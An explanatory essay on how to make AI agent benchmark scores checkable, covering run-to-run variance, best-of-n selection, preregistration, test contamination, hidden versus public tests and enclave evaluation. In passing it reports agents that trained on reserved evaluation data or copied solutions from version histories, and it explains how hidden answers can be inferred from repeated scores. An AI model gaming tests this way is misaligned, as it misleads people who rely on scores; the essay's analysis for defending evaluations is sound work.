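If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of its result on that task is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. If the tasks are independent, the variance of a run's score is the mean of p(1 − p) over the tasks, divided by the number of tasks. The difference between two runs' scores has twice that variance.

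In one case, the agent has a 70% chance of passing each task. The mean of p(1 − p) is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.21 / 200), or 4.6 points. In another, the agent always passes 108 tasks, never passes 28 and has an even chance on the remaining 64. Its expected score is still 70%, but only its results on those 64 tasks can vary, so the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.08 and the standard error is 2.8 points.

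| | Every task a 70% chance | Most tasks certain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference, one run each | 4.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Chance that two honest testers differ by 6 points or more | 19% | 3% |
| Standard error of the difference, five runs each | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Chance that two honest testers differ by 6 points or more | 0.3% | less than 0.001% |

In the first case, a gap of six points between single runs proves nothing. In the second it is suspicious, though about one in 30 honest attesters would show a gap that large by chance. Five runs on each side would settle the question either way. With one run each, the two sides cannot agree on the margin, because a score of 70% is compatible with both cases.

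Real agents seem closer to the second. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave eight systems the same 50 research questions 64 times each. It separated the variation between questions, which reflects difficulty, from the variation between attempts at the same question, which reflects the agent's inconsistency. Its figures imply a mean p(1 − p) of about 0.06 to 0.10 for all eight systems.

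The wider margin would be correct if the reader had used 200 new tasks from the same source, since those tasks might be harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of tasks "data noise" and the variation between attempts "prediction noise". The two add up to the total, which in the second case above is 0.21, with 0.13 from differences between tasks and 0.08 from differences between attempts. Only the 0.08 applies when someone repeats a test on the same tasks. The standard formula for a percentage, p(1 − p) with p at 70%, gives the full 0.21, so an attester who uses it to defend the gap is allowing for new tasks that the reader did not use.

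The uncertainty in a score can depend heavily on whether the questions stay the same. GPT-5 with web search scored 77.3% in Mustahsan and colleagues' test, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, even after 64 attempts at every question. That margin allows for a different choice of 50 questions, so a caller needs it to judge how the agent will do on other work. More attempts at the same questions can hardly reduce it. On the same 50 questions, the standard error is only about half a point, and this is the figure a reader needs to check whether the attester told the truth.

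### Repeats for every task

The attester can use the narrower margin only after running the test several times and recording how often the agent passed each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends something similar for the US government's guidance on testing language models, which in draft treated the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, that reports should include the variance for each task, and that a single run should not count as evidence of reliable capability. It adds that callers can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not around one that fails different tasks each time.

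Their own research shows how to get the margin from such a record. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on 15 models each task five times. They define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts that passed. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on each task, and 0 if it passes every task half the time. Consistency remained low even in recent models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), a reader can subtract the consistency from 1 and divide by 4 to get the mean of p(1 − p). A consistency of 0.68 gives the 0.08 in the dispute. With only five attempts per task, the result is about a fifth too low on average, and multiplying by 5/4 corrects this.

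In the earlier specimen record, all the measured variation comes from the 13 tasks out of 100 that the agent passed only sometimes. The standard deviation of a single run's score is 1.6 to 2.0 points, depending on how the passes were spread across those 13 tasks. Without the results for each task, a reader would have to assume that the agent had a 92% chance of passing each one, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

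Estimating the variation from the five overall scores instead wastes most of the information. When Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions with an even chance of success, the noise estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. Using very few attempts per question can also mislead. Mustahsan and colleagues found that one agent's results looked more consistent with two attempts per question than with 64. They recommend 8 to 16 attempts for well-structured tasks and at least 32 for hard, open-ended ones. Those numbers are for measuring consistency, and an attester who only needs a margin for the overall score on a few hundred tasks can use fewer.

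Sources differ somewhat on what a single run can show. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls it "one draw" and argues that even a small p-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance, cannot make a comparison of two single runs reliable. Wang's analysis suggests that this is too strict when the agent attempts each task independently, because a run of 200 tasks then contains 200 separate draws, and a statistical test across the tasks accounts for their randomness. The stricter view is right if something affects a whole run at once, such as an overloaded host that makes many tasks exceed their time limit. A reader with repeated runs can check for this by comparing the spread of the overall scores with the spread expected from the individual task results. In the specimen record, the five scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is consistent with the predicted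 range.

Results for each task also make spot checks possible. Suppose the attester in the dispute recorded five passes out of five on 12 tasks that the agent can never do, which would raise a true 64% to 70%. A reader picks 20 tasks at random from the 140 on which the attester claims a perfect record, and runs the agent five times on each. The sample has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 12, and the agent will fail every attempt at that task. If the attester's record is honest, the chance of five passes followed by five failures on any one task is at most 1 in 1,024, so a false alarm among the 20 is unlikely. The check takes 100 attempts, half as many as one full run.

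This works less well against a subtler attester, who improves the record only on tasks that the agent sometimes passes. A failure on any one of these tasks in the second test would look like ordinary bad luck, so the reader would have to add up the results over many tasks to detect the change. The method also assumes that both testers used the same model and setup.

### The best of ten honest runs

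An attester can inflate a score without fabricating any results by running the agent ten times and publishing only the best run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten is on average about 2.3 points above the true rate. The excess grows slowly with more attempts, to about 2.8 points for the best of 20 and 3.8 for the best of 100.

Checking the transcript won't reveal that the attester picked a high-scoring run, because the transcript is authentic. Repeating the test once is unlikely to reveal it either. The difference between two honest single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a gap of 2.3 points is unremarkable. If the reader makes many runs and finds that the published score was high, the attester can still say that it ran the test only once and got lucky.

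Chatbot Arena, a prominent leaderboard, ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit of luck alone, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within chance, given margins of error of about 20 points either way, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their view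 of their rivals.

Picking the highest score can also favour runs that broke the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main set of 312 runs, ten agents trained their program on data reserved for evaluation or used other forbidden information. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the averages. An attester who publishes only the top score therefore has particular reason to check how the agent got it.

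Selecting the best of several attempts is legitimate when the buyer receives the selected work. The same study found that keeping the best rule-abiding program out of three attempts gave a typical improvement of 0.0081 on flights the agents had never seen. A caller who hires the agent instead gets its next run, whose expected score is the agent's average.

### Registering runs in advance

The remedy is to announce the runs before making them and then publish them all. Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Psychologists now often publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so that readers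 can tell a planned test from a pattern the researchers found afterwards.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration even more, because another attempt takes seconds, costs cents and leaves no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates are drawn towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked almost any conclusion. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their tasks and scoring are fixed. This applies to an attester who uses a public test, although they can still choose the scaffold settings and the number of runs.

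Vaccaro's template covers much the same settings as the specimen record, plus a history of any pilot tests. An attester can put all of this in the hashed run plan, which should also fix the number of runs and define the headline score as the average of all runs. If a run fails because the host went down, the attester publishes the failure too and applies the exclusion rule it had already announced.

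Registration removes the benefit of secretly rehearsing with an unchanged agent. The attester may run the test 50 times beforehand, but the registered runs are new draws, so a lucky rehearsal has no effect on them. The attester could still register ten plans and publicise only the one with the best result. If a public log lists the plans under the hash of the agent's scaffold, readers can find the other nine, or at least see that nobody reported on them. Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule for leaderboards, under which every submitted score stays public and nobody can withdraw it. A provider could evade a search by making a trivial change to the scaffold to get a new hash, which is a reason to log the provider's name as well.

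A dishonest attester could also register five runs, make 50 and publish the best five as if they were the only ones. Their average would be about two and a half points too high. If the attester controls the model, seeds from a public draw prevent this, because each seed allows only one result. Most hosted services don't offer that control. Publishing the host's usage statement would reveal the extra runs, since 50 runs use about ten times as many tokens as five, unless the attester made them from a second account.

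Few testers currently register anything. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require registration, and that researchers in other fields recommend it even though it can make projects longer and more stressful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting tests of AI systems, includes an item on whether the developers of a test publicly registered its design before building it. An attester using an existing test has much less to do, since it only has to publish a plan that it needs anyway and then report every run.

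## Choosing between a public test and a hidden one

Readers can use registered plans and published transcripts only if they can see the tasks, which is why Mittal's notary uses a public test. But a provider can also see a public test and train a weak agent on its tasks and answers. The agent then passes, an honest attester signs the result, and every reader who repeats the test gets the same high score.

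A weak provider can therefore fake competence by paying the attester to lie or by getting hold of the answers. Publishing the test makes a bribe risky but the answers easy to get, and hiding it does the reverse. The provider will choose the cheaper method, so c, the extra cost of faking in Mittal's Theorem 2, is the lower of the two costs.

### The case for hiding: contamination

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so public test tasks can end up in the training data unintentionally. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by training small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply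 to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, every model scored roughly zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, so the figure of 100 copies may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger. Among the models tested, larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text reduced the gain, and commercial developers train on a great deal of fresh text.

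Temperature also affected scores. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one unlikely token can make a model depart from a memorised solution. Contaminated models therefore did best at temperature zero, which testers often choose to make results repeatable. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) bases a detection method on the similar idea that a model should produce the same solution in every session if it has memorised it, but varying solutions if it works them out. Identical solutions are only a reason to look closer, since a very easy task can also produce them.

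Most evidence from commercial models comes from SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test for coding agents until early 2026. Its 500 tasks come from public software projects, so the original fixes are also online. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which created this version of the test, describes having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

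GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included a reference to Django, the software in question, having added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

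Such recall proves that a model has seen a task but doesn't measure how much that raised its score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the gain by disguising the tasks. They renamed files and functions throughout each project, so that a component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded each description, changed the order of the code, and rewrote the part near the fault without changing its behavior. They ran each project's own tests to confirm that the fault remained and that everything else still worked.

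The disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect. The same disguise did not change scores on tasks created after the models' release, although the agents needed more steps, so it probably did not make the tasks harder to solve. Some of the drop may reflect general familiarity with famous projects rather than memory of particular tasks, and a caller who works on those projects would still benefit from that familiarity. For any other caller, an undisguised score is several points too high.

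### The case for publishing: other people can find the faults

A public test lets outsiders look for wrong answers, unfair grading and an unsuitable choice of tasks. These faults are common even in tests that experts have checked. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tasks required work that their descriptions never mentioned. In others, the grading rejected correct repairs over details, such as not naming a function "get_annotation" when the description never gave that name.

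These 82 or so faulty tasks make up about 16% of the test. An agent with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%. Near that limit, an agent gains most from remembering details that the task descriptions leave out, so the faulty grading gave contaminated agents an advantage.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks, because the sound ones can supply at most 70. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair would pass. According to The Decoder's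 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

Anyone could have carried out this audit, and at least one outsider did. In the LessWrong discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader describes checking the entire set and finding that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The reader reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply. Publishing a test lets outsiders find its faults, but the faults get fixed only if someone looks for them and the maintainers act.

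Outsiders can also rerun a public test, though this doesn't reveal faults in the tasks. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 using the same coding agent. The match is good evidence that OpenAI reported its result honestly, but both runs included the same broken tasks, so it doesn't show whether the score reflects programming ability.

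Public grading software has similar advantages, because outsiders can check it for errors. While working on their contamination study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. They worked with its developers to correct it, and the reference solutions then scored 100%. Scores that other researchers calculated with the program before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

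Stenstrom and colleagues keep their office tasks private but publish their procedure, code and some invented examples. They count the private tasks as a drawback of their approach and cite "unfalsifiability by the reader" as a known risk of private testing, meaning that a reader who suspects one of their scores is wrong cannot show it.

A tester can reduce this problem without giving up the tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would contain audit results, any requirements the grading assumes but the task doesn't state, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A tester could also publish most of this with a hidden test, if readers trust the auditor.

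### FrontierMath: a hidden test with an interested owner

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when outsiders have to rely on the organisation behind a hidden test. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a set of original problems that would take mathematicians hours or days to solve. It kept the problems unpublished to prevent contamination.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had paid for 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly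 before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI still did not initially explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them.

OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it did. But it was the only developer that could check its models' answers before release, and it published scores from its own tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI had no part in those tests and lists several possible reasons why OpenAI's results differed from Epoch AI's, including a more powerful scaffold, more computing time and a different selection of problems. Nobody without access to the problems could find out which of these mattered.

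Because the test was secret, Epoch AI also had to find the errors itself, as it published only a few sample problems. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reports that the first sample contained a formula that made no sense, and that apparently nobody had told the authors before. The problem's author confirmed and corrected the mistake, but thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense.

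The hidden problems had no such readers. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two of the hardest ones after faults in them had affected published scores. In May, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public.

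SWE-Bench Pro had faults on a similar scale even though its tasks were public, so secrecy can't be the only reason so many faults went unnoticed. But outsiders could check SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, whereas only Epoch AI could check its own hidden test. It deserves credit for doing so and publishing the faults it found.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, recommends that organisations outside the leading AI companies run hidden tests under strict access controls. This would avoid FrontierMath's ownership problem, provided the funding also came from outside those companies. Developers could still see the tasks during the test.

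### How secrecy is used up

If an agent's model runs on its developer's computers, the test's tasks reach the developer through its API, the interface other programs use to access the model. The developer can then read the tasks, unless it has promised not to keep requests and keeps that promise. It doesn't receive the official answers, but it could pay an expert to work them out or train its next model on similar tasks.

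The company Surge AI keeps the 25 research-level mathematics problems in RIEMANN-BENCH strictly secret "to ensure a fully unbiased evaluation", but running the test still sends them to model developers. In *RIEMANN-BENCH*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on each problem 100 times through the developers' APIs. Google and Anthropic each had two models in the test, so each company received every problem in 200 separate attempts. The agents could also search the web, so parts of the problems may have reached search engines.

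No model passed more than 6% of its attempts, so contamination had evidently not inflated the scores by much at that point. It could inflate the next generation's scores more, because developers will have had the problems for some time by then. The official answers could also contain errors, although two experts independently solved each problem before it entered the test, which is a stricter check than most tests get. With only 25 problems, one wrong official answer could change a score by up to four points, and readers can see only one problem, in outline.

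FrontierMath's withheld problems have had similar exposure. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, it had kept 20 of the tier's 48 problems from OpenAI. The API kept timing out, so Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. All 48 problems thus passed through OpenAI's computers. Even if no one at OpenAI looked at them, the secrecy of the 20 withheld problems then depended on how OpenAI handled the data.

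Stenstrom and colleagues limited this risk by using only hosts that agreed not to keep or collect the test's requests. An outsider can rarely verify that a host keeps this promise, though breaking it would expose the host to legal claims. A model with public weights avoids the problem because testers can run it on their own computers.

Chatbot Arena gives companies a supply of typical tasks, even though it has no fixed set that could leak. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. They also estimated that training on even a limited amount of it could improve a model's results on similar prompts by up to 112% in relative terms.

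### What repeated scores give away

A provider can work out the hidden answers to a test from its scores. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the tester reports a score for every set of answers that a provider submits. A provider that knows nothing about the subject guesses at random and scores about 50. It then changes its answer to question 1 and submits again. The score rises if the new answer is correct and falls if the old one was. By doing the same for each of the other questions, the provider learns every correct answer after 101 submissions.

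A tester might notice someone changing one answer at a time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a less obvious attack in which the provider submits many unrelated sets of random guesses. If a set scores below 50, the provider reverses all its answers. The provider then combines the sets by choosing the most common answer to each question. After 100 such submissions, the combined answers will score about 79 on the hidden test and about 50 on any new questions.

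Even without cheating, a developer who tries many changes to an agent and keeps those that raise the hidden score is partly selecting for luck on those tasks. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues distinguish between choosing all the versions in advance and choosing each one after seeing earlier scores. With k versions and n tasks, the largest error to expect in the scores grows in proportion to √(log k / n) if the developer chose the versions in advance. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 10 versions to 1,000 therefore multiplies the error by about 1.7 in the first case and by up to 10 in the second.

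Both papers describe a way to reveal less about the hidden answers. Dwork and colleagues compare an entry's score on a practice set with its score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the tester reports only the practice score, which contains almost no information about the hidden answers. Otherwise, the tester reports the hidden score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's method publishes a new score only if it beats the provider's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of five points, changing a single answer never produces a new score, so the provider learns nothing about that question.

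Tests of agents leak more slowly than this example suggests, because most tasks have too many possible answers for random guessing to work, and each submission is expensive. But testers often report results for each task, which reveal far more than a total. Readers of the repeated-run record use these results to calculate how much an honest score should vary. On a hidden test, the tester can instead report how many tasks the agent passed in no runs, one run, two runs and so on, without identifying the tasks. Readers can calculate the same margin from these counts.

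When Singh and colleagues criticised private testing on Chatbot Arena, the organisers replied that any company may submit more models, and that testing fewer versions than a competitor is not unfair treatment. This reasonably answers the complaint about unequal access, but it does not address the inflated scores.

### Publishing one part and hiding the other

A tester can publish half of the tasks and keep the other half secret. Outsiders can then check the public half for errors and rerun it. If an agent has trained on the public tasks, it should do noticeably better on them than on the hidden ones.

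With 100 tasks in each part and scores near 70%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 6.5 percentage points.

A gap is therefore clear evidence of contamination only if it is about 13 points or more. Chen and colleagues measured inflation of 6.0 to 14.4 points, and most of that range is below 13. The comparison would detect inflation of 6 points only about 15% of the time, and inflation of 14.4 points about 60% of the time. The tester would need more than 900 tasks in each part to detect inflation of 6 points 80% of the time.

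Running the agent more often has limited benefit, because one part may contain harder tasks. In the earlier example of an agent that always passes most tasks and always fails some, chance differences between attempts accounted for only 0.08 of the total variance of 0.21. Unlimited runs would remove that 0.08, but the tester would still need a gap of about 10 points.

FrontierMath is arranged this way, although the "open" part is open only to OpenAI. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* with those from its earlier test of GPT-5.2 Pro. Both sets of results predate the June corrections.

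| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if it had trained on them. But the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the withheld problems. Training on the other problems cannot explain that, so the 20 withheld problems may be easier. If so, their lower difficulty could also hide contamination.

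A tester can guard against this by dividing the tasks at random and running agents from several developers on both parts. If all the agents do better on the same part, that part is probably easier. If only one developer's agent does better on the tasks its developer could see, contamination is the more likely explanation.

Comparing each public task with a disguised version of itself is more sensitive, because the difficulty should be the same on both sides, leaving only the variation between attempts. In the example with a variance of 0.08, five runs of each version of 100 tasks give a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap of about 3.5 points is enough. This assumes that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder for an agent that has never seen them, and Chen and colleagues' results on new tasks support that assumption. Their software generates each disguise from a seed, so a tester could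 draw the seed after the agent is fixed and then publish it to let others rebuild the same tasks. The disguise removes familiar names and layouts, but an agent that remembers the idea behind a repair may still benefit.

For a few kinds of work, a test can be public and still have no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. An agent has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Each problem loses its value for testing once a solution is published. The approach also requires tasks where an answer can be checked without knowing it beforehand, which rules out summaries of indemnification clauses.

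For most agents, then, the choice depends on whom the result has to convince and how often the tester will reuse the tasks.

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A caller is choosing an agent for its own work | Hidden, based on work the caller has already checked | Replace tasks after sending them to a provider |
| An attester must convince callers who do not trust it | Public | Add a score on disguised or newly written tasks |
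| A tester is ranking agents from competing developers | Hidden, with no developer owning or paying for it | Limit scored submissions and have outside experts check the answers |
| A developer is improving an agent | Public | Keep a hidden set for a single final score |
| A reader suspects that contamination has inflated a public score | Disguised versions of the same tasks | Run both versions several times |
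| A researcher is measuring progress on problems that nobody has solved | Public, if a computer can check the answers | Remove each problem once someone publishes a solution |

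## Getting a checkable result from a hidden test

An attester who has to hide a test can still give other people something to check. The simplest methods need almost no resources, but readers have to wait until the attester releases the tasks. Other methods work while the test stays secret but require a second organisation or special hardware.

### Committing to the test in advance

The attester puts the tasks, the reference answers and the grader into one file and publishes the file's hash before testing any agent. When the attester later releases the file, anyone can check it against the published hash. Suppose an agent passes 78 of an attester's 100 hidden contracts, and the provider, who had hoped for 92, offers the attester money for a better result. The attester could swap 14 of the failed contracts for easy ones, but the new file would have a different hash, and anyone who checked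 the released file would notice.

The hash is no evidence that the contracts were a sensible choice, since it would match on release even if the attester had picked only short, easy ones from the start. It would also match if the attester had given the tasks to the provider beforehand or had never run the agent at all.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam built around such a commitment. The organisers publish the rules, the limits and a hash of the encrypted tasks. Entrants hand in their models, or commit to a fixed version of a hosted one, before anyone outside a small committee sees a task. The organisers run every entry with the same software and afterwards release the tasks and the scoring code. If they find an error in the grader during the event, they disclose it, correct it and rerun every entry. Any attester who publishes a hash needs a similar rule, because readers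 otherwise can't tell whether a change to the grader fixed an error or rigged the result.

A hash can also commit a judge to its scores. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, worry that a model acting as judge may score an answer differently when it knows which model wrote it. In their protocol, the judge chooses a score, adds a random string called a salt, and records the hash of both on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can quietly change. The judge learns which model wrote the answer only after recording the hash, and then publishes the score and the salt. Without the salt, anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matched. An attester who hashes short answers one by one needs a salt for the same reason.

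Their pilot tested whether blind marking is needed, not whether the protocol works in practice. Seven models marked three models' answers to 58 questions, once with the answering model's name hidden and once with it shown, in sessions that the researchers ran by hand on a website. One judge, GLM 5.1, gave the Indian model Sarvam M's answers to questions about the chip war seven more points when the name was shown. On factual questions, the name made little difference overall. The pilot is weak evidence of bias, because three of its 36 comparisons across the factual and subjective questions reached the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two.

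Pardasani and Singh demonstrated the protocol itself only on a local test ledger, without outside participants. The protocol commits the judge's score but not the tasks or reference answers, so it would not help a reader who doubts a hidden test. Pardasani and Singh also acknowledge that a judge might recognise an author by its style.

### Releasing used tasks

Outsiders can use a hash only after the attester releases the tasks, and an attester who needs the test again will not want to release all of them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round. The retired questions may become public, but they never count towards a new score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests an embargo that lasts, for example, one round of testing, with a release schedule that the attester documents in advance. A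 tester can also publish a small part of the test at the start. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released 1,200 prompts as a demonstration of AILuminate, a safety test with more than 24,000 prompts.

Suppose an attester has 400 hidden tasks and replaces 100 of them each year. Each task stays in use for four years on average, and tests in successive years share 300 tasks, so their scores are comparable. Once the attester releases the 100 retired tasks, readers can check them for faults, regrade the saved answers and rerun the agent. If the record names a fixed model version, the rerun is good evidence, because that version's training ended before the tasks became public. The attester therefore has to release the tasks while that version is still available.

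The attester should pick the retiring tasks by a public random draw, since it could otherwise release only its best ones. It should also commit to the agent's result on every task before the draw. Then, if it has recorded false passes on ten tasks that the agent can never do, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them will be among the 100 it must release.

Until the release, callers have to trust the attester's score. But an attester who signs a false score knows when others will be able to check it, and the risk of being caught restores part of c, the extra cost of faking competence in Mittal's theorem. This risk is a weaker deterrent than a public test because exposure comes later, and it has little effect on an attester who expects to be out of business by then.

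### A second examiner

Readers don't have to wait if the attester gives the hidden tasks to a second organisation, which runs the agent itself. If the two scores agree within the expected random variation, the attester probably did not invent its result, unless the two organisations colluded. The second organisation should therefore not depend on the attester or the provider for money. Agreement is not evidence that the tasks are sound, because both organisations used the same ones. Each additional organisation that receives the tasks could also leak them.

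The second organisation can instead write its own tasks of the same kind. Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, which other researchers wrote to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of some models in the Phi and Mistral families fell by up to 13% on the new set. Unlike a rerun of the original test, new tasks can expose an attester who gave the provider the original ones. If the scores on two independently written sets agree, leaked tasks or a few wrong reference answers are unlikely to explain the first score.

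The drawback is lower precision. The agent from the earlier dispute scores 70% on 200 tasks because it always passes some, never passes others and passes the rest half the time. If two honest examiners each run it once on the same tasks, their scores will differ by more than about 5.5 points one time in 20. If each has its own 200 tasks, that margin rises to 9 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 7. A larger gap could mean that one set is harder, which the examiners can check by running agents from several developers on both sets, as with a half-public test.

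### Running the test inside an enclave

Testing a secret model on its provider's computers normally exposes the tasks. An enclave avoids this. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, so the provider can put a model into it and the attester a test without either seeing the other's secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

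1. One party rents a machine whose processor and graphics chip both support enclaves. The processor encrypts everything that the enclave keeps in memory, using a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The party that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks for a hardware attestation, the chip's signed report of which software it is running. The machine hashes each layer of software before starting it, and the chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secrets that its maker built in. Each party includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can answer with an old report.
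3. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. For this it needs reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, bit for bit. Otherwise a matching hash would show that the software had not changed but not what it does. If someone has substituted different software, a single honest person who rebuilds it and publishes the mismatch is enough to expose this.
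4. The provider uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the attester uploads the tasks and the evaluation code. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved. Either may black out lines that contain trade secrets, provided that software in the enclave confirms that those lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

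The two parties then have good evidence that the approved code ran and that their secrets stayed inside the enclave, but other people need a public record. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) have the enclave sign a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks to a single result, and publish it in a public log. If the provider also serves the model from an enclave, a caller can confirm that the model answering its requests is the one that got the score.

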